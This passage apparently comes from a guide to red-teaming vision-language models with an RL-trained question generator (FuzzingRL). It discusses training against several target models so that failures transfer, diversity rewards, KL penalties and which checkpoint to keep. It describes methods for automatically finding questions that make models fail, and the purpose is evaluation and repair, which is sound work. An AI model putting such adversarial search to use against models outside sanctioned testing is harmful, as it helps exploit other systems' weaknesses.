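Choosing a checkpoint limits the damage from specialization but doesn't change what the generator learns, whereas training against several targets at once does. Suppose one question fools only target A and another fools targets A, B and C. With A as the only target, both questions score 1. If the score is the average over all three targets, the first scores 1/3 and the second scores 1, so the generator learns to produce questions that exploit shared weaknesses.

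Averaging over the targets is less strict than requiring all of them to fail, but it gives the generator more to learn from. If three targets each failed 15% of the questions independently, all three would fail only about 0.3% of them. Most groups of questions would then contain no question that all three failed, so under the stricter rule the generator could learn little beyond how to keep its questions answerable.

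Searching against several models at once has some support from research on reward models. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work in which ensembles, groups of models that score together, reduced the effects of over-optimization. However, attacks on an image's pixels rarely transfer to new VLMs even when several VLMs guided the search, so more targets do not guarantee transfer. Extra targets also multiply the answers the tester has to collect and judge, and a model used as a target cannot serve in a held-out panel afterwards. An office with access to only four model families might do better to train on one or two and keep the others for testing.

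When Jain and colleagues removed their rewards for variety, the questioner repeated a few templates and the target failed more often. Increasing the number of questions per image from one to four raised the number of skills covered from 78 to 137 and lowered the target's failure rate on valid questions from 49.41% to 42.79%. Training the questioner on existing sets of difficult questions before reinforcement learning raised the score for diversity of meaning from 64.96 to 85.41 and the failure rate from 47.58% to 50.73%, but reduced the number of skills covered from 126 to 109.

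All of those failure rates were measured on the target, so they do not show whether variety helps questions transfer to other models. It probably helps somewhat, because a generator that relies on many weaknesses loses less if one of them is specific to the target. A tester could check by training one generator with the variety terms and one without, then comparing their gains on a selection panel.

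FuzzingRL's loss also includes a KL term, which penalizes drift from the starting generator. Gao and colleagues found that, with reward models, this kind of penalty raised the proxy's score at any given distance from the starting point but not the gold score. It just made training settle at a shorter distance, which had much the same effect as stopping early. A stronger penalty may therefore not keep FuzzingRL's questions general as they get harder. However, Gao and colleagues warn that their result may depend heavily on their training settings, and nobody has tested it for question generators.

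If it holds for them, the strength of the penalty and the number of rounds are two ways of making the same choice. A tester would gain little by tuning both, so it would be simpler to fix a moderate penalty in advance and tune only the number of rounds.

### When only one model matters

Some testers have no reason to care about transfer. A developer repairing its own VLM needs to know about that model's failures, including those no other model shares. So does an office that has bought a VLM and will use only that version. In the invented example, both should ignore the panel and use round 6, or continue training as long as the target's failure rate keeps rising.

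They still need new photographs, the limits on unanswerable and repetitive questions, and people to check a sample of the failures. Checking becomes more important as training continues. Late in training, Jain and colleagues' questioner began describing some objects by their appearance instead of naming them, for example as a "surface sprinkled with granular elements". A question like that may be a fair test of vision, or it may be too vague for a person to answer.

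The last checkpoint may also miss failures that earlier ones found. Jain and colleagues saw their questioner focus on estimating quantities and recognizing interactions early in training, then move away from them. Questions about identifying people or things and about spotting anomalies appeared only later. A developer should therefore keep the failures found in several rounds, because earlier weaknesses may remain after the questioner stops producing questions about them.

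The panel matters again once the developer plans to replace the model, because a new version may not share the old one's particular weaknesses. The developer can use the round-6 questions to repair the current model and test the next one with the checkpoint selected using the panel.
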